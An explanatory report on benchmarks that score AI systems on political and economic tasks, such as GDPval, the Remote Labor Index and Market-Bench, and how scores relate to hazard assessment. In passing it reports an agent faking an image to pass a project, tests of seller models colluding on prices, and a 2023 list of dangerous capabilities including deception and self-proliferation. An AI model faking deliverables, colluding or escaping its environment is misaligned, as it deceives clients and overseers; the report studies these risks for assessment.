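# Benchmarks for the political and economic effects of AI systems, and their use in hazard assessment

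## What is being measured, and what a hazard is

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The best-known benchmarks set problems in mathematics, programming and computer security, where a program can often mark an answer right or wrong within seconds. In a smaller body of work, researchers try to score political and economic tasks, such as persuading voters, bargaining, setting prices, predicting whether a bill will pass, or helping somebody gain power. Some benchmark builders want to know how useful AI systems are. Others want to know how dangerous the systems are. They hope to use the scores in hazard assessment, the part of safety work that identifies what harm something could do, though whether a score helps depends on what the benchmark measures.

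### Capability, propensity and effect

An AI system that negotiates rents has capabilities, propensities and effects. Being able to talk a landlord down by 10% is a capability. Bluffing when the truth would do, or working harder for landlords than for tenants, is a propensity. A change in rents that results from half the tenants in a town using the system is an effect. A benchmark can measure capability or propensity, depending on how its designers write and score the tasks. Its scores are evidence about effects only if someone also shows that they correlate with changes outside the test.

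A capability is what a system can do when somebody prompts and equips it to do its best. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical version of this idea: a system has the capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". It also separates competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is demonstrating it. Good performance is evidence of competence, but a low score may only mean that the tester prompted the system badly. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. It cites a competition that found over 60,000 exploits against the safety guardrails of 19 deployed AI systems.

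A propensity is what a system tends to do or refuse to do, whether on request or when left to act on its own. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue that propensities need a different mathematics from skills. Item response theory, the standard statistical model of exam results, suits skills because it assumes that more skill never hurts. It puts the probability of success at σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the item, a sets how sharply success rises as ability passes difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A propensity, however, can be too strong or too weak. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% gamble is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), and an agent can miss it by being too cautious or too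 reckless. So they multiply two curves, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the product to peak at 1. Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only between the lower limit l and the upper limit u.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then used prompts to push six families of language models up and down four such scales. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and capabilities and propensities together predicted it better than either did alone. This is decent evidence that the distinction is useful, although the four scales (a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a habit of answering beyond one's knowledge) have little to do with politics. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the list to 28, including need for power and Machiavellianism. One language model wrote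 the test items, and another judged which levels of the trait each item separates, without seeing the intended answer. The two agreed exactly on 30.5% of the items and came within one level at both ends of the range on 83.2%, so the instruments are still rough. This comparison tests the items, not any AI system.

An effect is a change in the world that follows from people using a system, such as a change in votes, wages, prices or laws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a system that completes a task in a test may seldom attempt it elsewhere, may fail at it half the time, or may run in a setting that blocks the consequences. The paper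 also cautions that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

### Hazard and risk

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) observes that writers on AI often use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably. Safety engineers and disaster planners distinguish between the two, for reasons that are easiest to explain using the example of a flood and a town.

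A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a flood. A flood's height and force can be measured without knowing what is in its path. Disaster planners use "exposure" for the people and property in that path. Vulnerability is how badly they would suffer in the flood, which depends on whether the houses are timber or stone and whether anyone gets a warning. UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015), a United Nations study, describes disaster risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, normally expressed as the probability of loss over a given period. Product-safety standards define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies that definition to AI. The definitions are compatible, since exposure and vulnerability are a large part of what makes harm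 from a given flood likely or severe.

Suppose the river floods once in a hundred years on average, 400 houses stand on the plain, and a flood destroys half of the houses it reaches. The town then loses two houses a year on average (0.01 × 400 × 0.5). If it moves 300 of the houses uphill, the loss falls to half a house a year, even though the river floods as often as before. Decisions about where to build can also increase risk. PreventionWeb's online encyclopedia, *Understanding disaster risk*, cites building chemical plants in flood plains as a short-sighted decision that puts people at risk.

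Uplift is how much better an actor who intends harm does with a given tool than with the next best means. Suppose a saboteur could cut through the town's levee in a night with a spade or in an hour with an excavator. The excavator gives him almost no uplift if the levee is unguarded, but a great deal if a patrol passes every two hours, because he could then finish only with the excavator. The nearest term in the International AI Safety Report is "marginal risk", the risk that releasing a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

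For AI, "reach" is a better word than "exposure", because the literature on jobs already uses "AI exposure" for the degree to which AI could affect an occupation. Reach is the share of a target population that encounters a system's output and pays attention to it. In an invented example, a chatbot changes the votes of 5 in every 100 people who discuss an election with it. If 2% of voters have such a conversation, the chatbot changes one vote in a thousand. If a human canvasser would have changed the votes of 4 in 100 of the same people, the uplift is 1 in 100, or one vote in five thousand across the electorate. Vulnerability depends partly on how close the race is and partly on how open people are to changing their minds. The comparison with the river is imperfect on this last point, because one can measure the height of a flood where there are no houses, whereas the figure of 5 in 100 already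 depends on who took part in the experiment.

Papers differ on whether vulnerability includes exposure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines vulnerability as exposure and sensitivity together. Its experts agreed that AI users are extremely vulnerable to the centralization of power. Under that definition, the rating could mean that a great many people depend on AI systems or that those who do would be badly harmed, and the remedies would differ. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) keeps exposure and vulnerability separate and adds response, meaning what people do to prevent or limit the harm. Response covers much more in politics and markets than in a flood, where it means sandbags and evacuation.

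### What makes a task political or economic

In this report, a task is political or economic if success at it changes who holds resources, offices, votes or rule-making power, or if it requires predicting such changes. Writing a speech for a candidate and forecasting a vote in parliament both qualify. Proving a theorem does not, even if the theorem later turns out to be useful.

Such tasks are harder to turn into a benchmark than mathematics is, mainly because other people respond. A proof remains valid whatever other mathematicians do, but a price cut that wins customers on Monday may win none by Friday, once the shop across the street has matched it. Success also depends on how good the rivals are. If both candidates in an election take advice from the same excellent AI system, one of them still loses, and the system's score against weak opponents does not help predict which one. This is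 one reason why a capability score can be a poor guide to a system's effects even when the test is well made. The International AI Safety Report similarly states that the social impact of a given level of AI capability depends on where people deploy systems, how they use them and how different actors respond.

There is often no answer key either. A forecast of whether a bill will pass can be checked once parliament votes, but advice on how to get it passed can never be fully checked, because nobody sees what would have happened if the bill's sponsors had acted differently. Results also take months or years, and by then the developer may well have replaced the system. Test designers therefore use substitutes, such as expert graders, simulated opponents, or short experiments with volunteers, which produce scores sooner but make the test less like the real task.

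### The 2023 list of dangerous capabilities

The question entered AI safety in a recognisable form with *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), whose 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. The paper proposed that developers test general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities and for the propensity to apply them harmfully. It defined "extreme" as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable disruption of the social and political order. Its examples of disruption include war between states, a serious decline in the quality of public discourse, and the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments.

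Shevlane and colleagues' table of dangerous capabilities has nine entries: cyber-offense, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is under test) and self-proliferation (its ability to escape its environment and keep itself running). Persuasion and manipulation covers shaping people's beliefs, even toward untrue ones, and getting people to do things they would not otherwise do. Political strategy is the "social modelling and planning necessary for an actor to gain and exercise political influence". The model must be able to do this in scenarios with multiple actors and rich social context, not only on a small scale. For example, they suggest that such a model might score highly in forecasting competitions on global affairs or political negotiations.

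That illustration is narrower than the definition, since a good forecaster of elections need not know how to win one. Forecasting is the part of political strategy that can be scored against known answers. The difficulty of testing the rest also shows in the paper's survey of early work, which mentions tests of self-proliferation, cybersecurity skills, buying chemical compounds and manipulation, but none of political strategy. The manipulation test is a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model must lead an unaware human partner to say a chosen word. Manipulation has since become a standard item in risk assessment. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the four risks that providers must always assess under the European Union's code of practice for AI include harmful manipulation but not political strategy.

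Shevlane and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment (a model pursuing ends that its developers did not intend). This rule is based on hazard, so developers can apply it before they have figures on reach or vulnerability. The case for acting this early is strong where a single success could kill thousands, as with a biological weapon. It is weaker for political influence, because the harm usually depends on many people, who can ignore the influence, resist it or copy it.

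*Model evaluation for extreme risks* acknowledges part of this problem. It excludes "structural" risks, those that depend especially on how an AI system interacts with larger social, political and economic forces, on the grounds that model evaluation sheds less light on them. It also lists as a limitation that human civilisation might prove less resilient to powerful AI than expected, a question of vulnerability that no test of a model could settle. Google DeepMind's accompanying post, *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, says that the tests could miss some risks because they "depend too heavily on factors external to the model", such as social, political and economic forces. Political strategy is among the capabilities to test for, but much of the harm it could do depends on forces that the tests do not capture.

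Researchers disagree about what to measure. Some would measure economic work directly by giving AI systems tasks that professionals are paid to do, as OpenAI does in its benchmark GDPval. Others test strategy in games and simulations, where opponents can respond to a move. A third group runs experiments on people to measure how much a conversation with an AI system changes what they believe or do. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) counts refusals to find out whom a model will help to gain power and at whose expense. Other scholars think the danger lies in institutions, in who controls the systems and who can check them, so they expect little from any test of a model.

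## The case for measuring economic work directly

The first reason to test AI systems on paid work is that figures on adoption, usage and GDP growth arrive late. New technologies can take decades to spread, as electricity and computers did, because firms have to change their procedures and governments their rules. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, call these figures "lagging indicators of AI impacts" and argue that testing models directly allows researchers to "assess economic relevance ahead of widespread adoption". A government that knows early which work AI systems can do has time to plan retraining or change its tax law, which it may not have if it waits for employment figures.

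Results on paid work are also easier to interpret than exam scores. Predicting wages from a mathematics score requires a theory of how jobs use mathematics. If a model drafts a lease as well as a property lawyer does, much of that theory is unnecessary, because people already pay for leases. Most benchmarks have little to do with ordinary jobs. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that topics like mathematics and coding take up 39.7% of benchmarking effort, while the related occupations account for 3.5% of US jobs.

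Producing a spreadsheet counts as an economic task because the fees for such work, added up over an occupation, are people's incomes. This holds even though a single spreadsheet changes almost nothing about who holds resources.

### GDPval

OpenAI chose the occupations in GDPval by starting with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Within each sector, its researchers looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages, and they ended up with 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year. They classified occupations using O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in their jobs. GPT-4o labelled each task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its total, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency.

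Professionals with at least four years of experience, and 14 on average, then wrote the test tasks. OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Each professional wrote a request like those that come up in their job, attached any files it required, and supplied a finished product such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or an engineering drawing. Every task went through at least three human reviews. The full set has 1,320 tasks, about 30 per occupation, and OpenAI published 220 of them. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

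Another professional from the same occupation sees the request and the files, then ranks two or more unlabelled products. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. OpenAI ran each model three times on each of the 220 public tasks, and three graders judged every run. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work beat or tied with the human expert's. A model exactly as good as the experts would score somewhat above 50%, because ties count in its favour. The blinding was imperfect because Grok 4 occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Two graders' verdicts on the same piece of work agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when only one of them called a tie.

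In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. Win rates were highest on tasks under two hours and fell as tasks got longer. In a side experiment, GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data. All seven models in that first round have since had successors, so the figures are now a baseline and don't show how current systems perform.

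The paper gives a formula for converting a model's win rate into time saved. Suppose a professional tries the model once, checks the result, and does the whole job herself if it is not good enough. Her expected time is M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the time the model takes, R is the time she needs to review its work, w is the model's win rate, and H is the time she would need without it. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than a person, but at its win rate of 39% the full procedure takes about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times faster than working alone. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the procedure would take longer than working alone. The procedure starts to save time when the win rate reaches a little under 30%.

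The formula leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 work that had lost, they rated about 3% of it as catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud. They judged the model's version better in about 23% of cases, which gives some idea of how noisy expert judgment is.

### EconEvals and the simulated worker

GDPval covers fewer than 5% of US occupations. Wan and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, try to cover nearly all US occupations with a suite called EconEvals (unrelated to the tests of economic decision-making with the same name). They use the whole O*NET taxonomy, which divides US work into 1,016 occupations, 2,087 "detailed work activities" and 18,796 tasks. Several occupations can share a work activity, such as "Write computer programming code", but each task belongs to one occupation.

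Where they could, they took queries from real users. They pooled about 4.5 million public conversations with chatbots and searched for those that resembled O*NET tasks. Cheap language models, then more expensive ones, filtered out false matches. This left at least 50 queries for each of 143 activities, or 6.9% of the total. In a hand-checked sample of 50 matches, about 91% were correct.

Synthetic queries fill the gaps. GPT-5-mini plays a worker with an invented employer and career history, and an interviewer asks for a prompt that cut the time this worker spent on a given task by 90 to 100%. GPT-5.2 then checks that someone in the occupation would really do this and that the prompt contains enough information to answer. If the prompt fails, the interviewer asks for one that saved less time, and keeps lowering the time saved until a prompt passes.

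Ten models answered queries from 226 of the resulting benchmarks, and a model judge (a language model used as a grader) compared each answer with one from a reference model, o3-mini. GDPval scores are instead relative to a human professional. For the occupations that both EconEvals and GDPval cover, their scores had an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean that they put the models in the same order. EconEvals, the cheaper test, therefore recovers a good part of GDPval's ordering.

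Wan and colleagues put the cost of producing EconEvals queries for the GDPval occupations at under $1,000, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's own tasks. OpenAI's paper does not give GDPval's cost, so they estimated it. For each of the 44 occupations, they multiplied 30 tasks by five reviews, 109 minutes per review and the average hourly wage, which gave a total of $566,296. They have low-to-medium confidence in this estimate and think it is probably too low because it leaves out the time spent writing the tasks. They also concede that GDPval's data are better. For example, a GDPval task may require a finished legal brief, while an EconEvals query covers some of the research behind it.

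None of these scores measures how many minutes anyone would save. To assess time savings, economists use task exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could speed up substantially. For most earlier estimates, a person or a language model read a list of AI capabilities and used a rubric to rate how far they would help with each task. Wan and colleagues replace the rubric with a simulated worker. A language model playing the worker breaks a task into steps and estimates how many minutes each one takes. It then reads a chatbot's answer to one of the synthetic prompts and goes through the steps again, identifying where help of that quality would save time. A further pass removes steps that belong to some other task. The simulation runs three times, and the task counts as exposed if the median saving is at least 25%.

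On this measure, current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 46.6% of occupations, compared with 68.7% under the rubric. The example of a restaurant host taking reservations shows why the estimates differ. The rubric-based estimate is that AI could save 80 to 100% of the time, while the estimate from the simulated host is 0 to 25%, because a chatbot with no connection to the waiting list or the telephone can do little more than write messages.

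This method is a real improvement, but it doesn't use timings of restaurant hosts at work. The steps, the minutes and the savings all come from language models, which may share the same errors about the job. Taking the median of three runs reduces random error but not shared bias. The 46.6% is best read as a careful guess about what is possible, and Claude has so far seen little use for most of the tasks counted as exposed.

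In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) measured AI usage and capability on the same O*NET scale. They took 789,768 work-related ChatGPT conversations from a public dataset and matched most of them to O*NET tasks. Arts, business, finance and programming appeared more often than their share of US employment would suggest, while legal work was surprisingly rare. For nine occupations that appeared frequently, they generated almost 5,000 workplace scenarios, each with an answer key listing the software calls a correct solution needs.

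The one model tested at length, Kimi K2.5, made about 60% of the required calls correctly and averaged 4.08 out of 5 for completing the workflow. It usually had the right plan but often got the details wrong. Help from a simulated user improved its workflow score but made its individual calls less accurate. Kimi also wrote the scenarios and simulated the software, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would handle software it did not simulate.

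### From task scores to exposure: computer programmers

Suppose that, in a hypothetical comparison on 50 programming queries, the judge prefers model A's answers to o3-mini's 70% of the time and model B's answers to o3-mini's 60% of the time. This result ranks A above B, but it does not show whether either model would save a programmer an hour.

The exposure estimate starts from the O*NET task of writing, analysing and rewriting programs with the help of workflow charts. In the example Wan and colleagues give, the simulated programmer is designing a program that reconciles records with a ledger, and breaks the work into eight steps.

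| Step | Minutes without AI | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify requirements with the product manager | 30 | 10 |
| Review existing code and documentation | 45 | 10 |
| Draw the workflow diagram | 60 | 25 |
| Define data models and interfaces | 40 | 17 |
| Write the core algorithm in pseudocode | 45 | 25 |
| Divide the work into subtasks and estimate effort | 20 | 10 |
| Walk colleagues through the design | 25 | 8 |
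| Revise and publish the design | 25 | 10 |

The steps take 290 minutes in total, and the chatbot saves 115 of them, or 40%. The official figure may differ, because the method discards some steps as irrelevant before computing the saving. Still, the saving for any two or more of these steps combined is above 25%, so the task counts as exposed either way.

Now suppose the occupation has ten tasks and six of them pass the same test. Its exposure is 60%, so it is among the 46.6% of occupations. But exposure counts tasks, which take different amounts of time. If the six exposed tasks fill only 10 hours of a 40-hour week and AI saves 40% of those hours, the programmer gains four hours, a tenth of her week.

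Her productivity depends on how she uses the four hours. Her output rises by a ninth if she spends them on more of the same work, but not at all if she spends them waiting for a colleague to approve the design. Her job also depends on demand. If customers want no more software than before, her employer needs 10% fewer hours of programming. If software becomes cheaper and they order 20% more, the employer needs 8% more hours (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08), and an exposed occupation grows. Wan and colleagues say that exposure guarantees neither higher productivity nor job displacement, and measuring those effects requires payroll data and field studies.

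### Whole projects: the Remote Labor Index

A worker who is good at every step can still fail to deliver the job, so *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on entire freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, developed the index together. Scale AI says that freelance work gives the clearest view of what agents can do on their own.

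Most of the projects come from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, who sold their old work to the researchers for an average of $41 per project. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished product. After filtering, 240 projects remained in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, product design, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so that developers cannot train on them.

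The agent receives the brief and the files. Three evaluators then compare its product with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most evaluators judge the agent's product at least as good as the freelancer's. Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because evaluators who each rejected 97% of the products at random would agree about 94% of the time.

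When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. The projects it completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' products and missing parts in 35.7%. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

The rate has since risen quickly. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 completes 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. These three still led the ranking on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page in July 2026. The increase from 2.5% to 15.8% comes from both better models and better tools, though both count towards capability. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised their drafts. Their spending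 limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, up from $30.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with a model judge. It tuned the judge to match human verdicts on four earlier agents, then applied it to two new ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while humans had accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model did not contain, which an evaluator could notice only by opening the 3D file. The judge still put the agents in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. EconEvals relies on a model judge for all its scoring, so its rankings may well be sound, but its scores should not be read as the share of work that a model can do.

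### Why the two figures are so far apart

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. Somerstep and colleagues attribute the gap partly to each team having created its own tasks. They are surely right, but some differences between the tasks matter more than others.

The kind of work probably matters most. GDPval's tasks tend to involve documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models handle well. The index has a large share of design, video, audio and 3D work, where an agent must operate graphical software and judge the result by eye. Its selection rules also excluded some work that suits AI, such as back-end programming, which evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser. A different but equally reasonable sample of freelance jobs would probably have given a higher figure.

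An agent also has more ways to fail on a whole project. Suppose a project has ten parts and the agent gets each right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The agent would score 80% on a test of the separate parts, but a client who needs all ten would accept only 11% of its projects (0.8 to the tenth power). The real numbers are unknown, but a gap this large can arise without a large difference in skill.

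Task length does not consistently predict whether AI systems succeed. GDPval win rates fall as tasks get longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the index stayed flat or rose slightly with the hours a human had needed. Agents finish some long coding and digital art projects in minutes but fail at short projects such as transcribing music.

The two benchmarks also use different grading standards, though the effect of this is unclear. GDPval graders say whether they prefer the model's product or the human's, so a model can lose with usable work. The most common verdict on GPT-5's losing products was "acceptable but subpar". A model can also win with work that no client would pay for, if the human's version is worse. Evaluators for the index decide whether a client would accept the product, which is much closer to what an employer wants to know before dismissing anyone.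 The index is the better guide to whether entire jobs will be automated, but GDPval is better for predicting how useful AI will be to people who keep their jobs and check its work.

Newer results suggest that the low figures are not due only to 3D modelling. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from everyday work at Epoch AI, a research institute. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capabilities. Because the results reflect one employer's idea of good work, they are more a useful anecdote than a measurement.

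Benchmark designers also disagree about which work to test. In *GDPx*, a benchmark from the commercial newsletter SemiAnalysis, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the best models earn back their high price, so they test chip design, cybersecurity, finance and eight others. The best model scored 12% when the benchmark came out in November 2026. Choosing fields by expected revenue makes sense for an investor, but the resulting benchmark is less suited to hazard assessment because GDPx excludes government by design.

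GDPval includes government work, and in the 2025 results the strongest models came close to the experts on it. But GDPval excludes tasks that require communication between people, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require dealing with the client. A procurement officer can write excellent tenders and still negotiate badly with suppliers, so even a high score on self-contained work doesn't show that a model can negotiate.

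## The case for testing strategy in games and simulations

A benchmark made of documents has no second party to negotiate with, so some researchers build small artificial worlds, such as a market with hidden demand, an auction with rival bidders, or a parliament whose parties can vote a text down. The AI system makes a move, the world responds, and a program computes the score. If this works, developers could test bargaining and political strategy as routinely as they test programming, without recruiting volunteers. However, somebody has to write the rules for how the world responds, and the quality of those rules limits how informative a score can be.

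An early test of this kind used the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players control the powers of Europe before the First World War. Players negotiate in private, write down their moves at the same time, and are free to break their promises. In 2022, Meta reported that its system Cicero, which joined a language model to a separate planning program, had scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran about two dozen games between Cicero and people and concluded that it won mainly through strategy, while its persuasion and deception remained limited. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, wrote software that lets general-purpose language models play the full game without special training, and found that the larger models did best.

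Even when a game has a clear winner, it can be unclear which skill led to the win. This is a problem of construct validity, or whether a score measures the thing it is named after. In a simulated market, the designer can at least isolate one skill and calculate how much perfect play would have earned.

### Markets with a known best answer

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) introduces three tests of this kind. (The suite of the same name by Wan and colleagues is unrelated.) In each test, an AI agent acts in a market for 100 rounds and has to discover how the market works by trial and error. It can look up its earlier results and leave itself notes between rounds.

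In the procurement test, the agent buys equipment for a workforce on a fixed budget. It sees the prices of bundles but not how effective each product is. Its score is the number of workers its best plan supports, divided by the largest number the budget could support. In the scheduling test, the agent assigns workers to tasks without knowing who prefers what. After each attempt, it is shown a few "blocking pairs", each a worker and a task that would both do better with each other than with their current match. An assignment with no blocking pairs is stable and scores 100%, while a random assignment scores zero on average.

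In the pricing test, the agent sets prices for one to ten products while market conditions drift in a regular pattern. A simplified, invented example shows how the scoring works. A shop sells one product, which costs it $1, and has 100 potential customers. The number who buy is 100 × e^(2 − x) / (1 + e^(2 − x)), where e is about 2.718 and x is the price divided by α. The factor α acts like a general price level, so when it doubles, a price of $4 has the same effect on customers as $2 had before. Profit, in constant dollars, is (x − 1) times the number of units sold. Setting its derivative to zero gives x = 2 + e^(2 − x), so x is about 2.57. The best price is therefore $2.57 when α is 1 and $5.13 when α is 2.

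| Price level α | Price charged | Units sold | Profit | Share of best possible profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | 50 | $50.00 | 88% |
| 1 | $2.57 | 36 | $56.70 | 100% |
| 1 | $4.00 | 12 | $35.80 | 63% |
| 2 | $2.57 | 67 | $19.00 | 34% |
| 2 | $5.13 | 36 | $56.70 | 100% |

An agent that finds the best price and then stops adjusting it drops to a score of 34% once the price level has doubled, even though it is selling more than ever. The real test counts only the last 50 rounds, after the agent has had time to experiment, and divides its profit by what perfect pricing would have earned in those rounds. A score of 88% therefore means, for any model in any year, that the agent earned 88% of the available profit.

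Most business simulations have no known maximum score. In Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine and is scored on profit, but Fish and colleagues quote its designers as saying that the score has no defined upper limit. Researchers can compare a $5,000 profit with another model's, but they can't tell from it whether a competent shopkeeper would have made $6,000 or $60,000, or when the test has become too easy to be useful.

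Fish and colleagues tested eight models released between May 2024 and November 2025. At the hardest level, scores rose with release date by an average of 41 percentage points a year in procurement, 50 in scheduling and 18 in pricing. Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 99.6% on hard procurement, which leaves little room to measure further improvement at that level. The designers can generate larger problems by changing a few parameters, an advantage over benchmarks like GDPval that depend on professionals to write each task.

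The trends are good evidence that models have got better at learning from trial and error, but much weaker evidence of how well they would run a shop. This is because demand in the pricing test follows a single formula, the drift is predictable, and no competitor cuts its prices in response.

### Markets with rivals

*Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) does without a known optimum and puts 20 language models into one market as competing retailers. Each retailer starts with 22,500 units of money. In each of six rounds, it bids for limited stock, sets its retail prices and writes an advertising slogan. The highest bidders win the stock and pay what they bid. The researchers chose this rule so that models would have to guess what their rivals will do. If winners paid the next-highest bid, a common alternative, the best policy would be to bid what the goods are worth.

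A shop's slogan affects which buyers consider it. Every simulated buyer has a hidden description, built around a leaning such as thrift, ethics or quality. A program turns the slogan and the description into lists of numbers and computes how similar they are. The more similar they are, the more likely the buyer is to consider that shop. Of the shops it considers that still have stock, the buyer then chooses the one with the lowest price.

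Averaged over ten runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 36,589 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 26,104, together just over half of the combined profit of all 20 models. OpenAI's o3 came third with 13,368. Zheng and colleagues describe this pattern as winner-take-most. Model size was a poor guide to profit. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, earned 7,565, while a version of ERNIE 4.5 with 300 billion earned 1,360. All 20 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is already out of date, but the winner-take-most pattern may well continue with newer models.

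The reasons for a model's success are clearer here than in Diplomacy. Profits ranged from a small loss to 36,589, while the slogans' average match with buyers ranged only from 0.64 to 0.69, so the winners probably owed their lead to buying and pricing. The test is therefore a weak measure of salesmanship. A slogan succeeds by resembling a text about the customer, and whether it would persuade a real customer would have to be tested on people. Some of the variation in profits is also unrelated to commercial skill. Qwen3 30B-A3B earned zero because it never submitted a valid bid, and one formatting error is enough to shut a retailer out of the auction.

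A retailer's profit in Market-Bench also depends on the other 19 retailers. Without the two Gemini models, o3 would very likely earn more without having become any better. The design with rivals is closer to a real market, but no single test seems able to offer that and also give scores that can be compared over the years, as the design without rivals does.

### Choices without a right answer

A manager or a minister would want to know an AI adviser's tendencies as well as its skill. Fish and colleagues also designed "litmus tests", which measure these tendencies by giving a model two conflicting goals. One sets patience against impatience. Another asks the model to assign tasks to workers when the efficient assignment is unequal. A third places several models in a market as sellers and measures how far they lean towards competition or towards collusion, which means keeping prices high together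 at the customers' expense.

A seller may set a high price because it is colluding or because it is bad at pricing. Each litmus test therefore produces three scores. The litmus score shows which of the two goals the model favors and how strongly, and the reliability score shows whether it does so consistently. The competency score shows whether the model is capable of choosing well, using the same or a very similar task with a single clear goal. If a model cannot find the profitable price when it is the only seller, its prices in a market with other sellers are weak evidence of which goal it favors.

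Most recent models scored high on competency and reliability. For the patience test, Fish and colleagues tried 36 versions of the prompt and found that the wording made little difference. They also compared their results on efficiency versus equality with two existing measures of political bias, and found that models that preferred equality tended to be more favourable to the US Democratic Party. This modestly supports the idea that a stylised task can detect a wider disposition, although the same training could produce both tendencies without either causing the other.

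Foreign policy questions are even less likely to have a right answer. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tests what language models recommend to governments in a crisis. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, developed the test with Scale AI. It has 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one of them, a state has declared a border treaty void, its neighbour considers the matter settled, and the model must advise the first state either to accept this or to send troops into the disputed area. The researchers wrote the scenarios about "Actor A" and "Actor B", then substituted real countries to produce 66,473 questions.

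The seven models differed a good deal. In scenarios with two options, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17% of the time, compared with about 45% for the smallest Llama model tested, according to CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* page. All seven models showed some bias by country, often recommending less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

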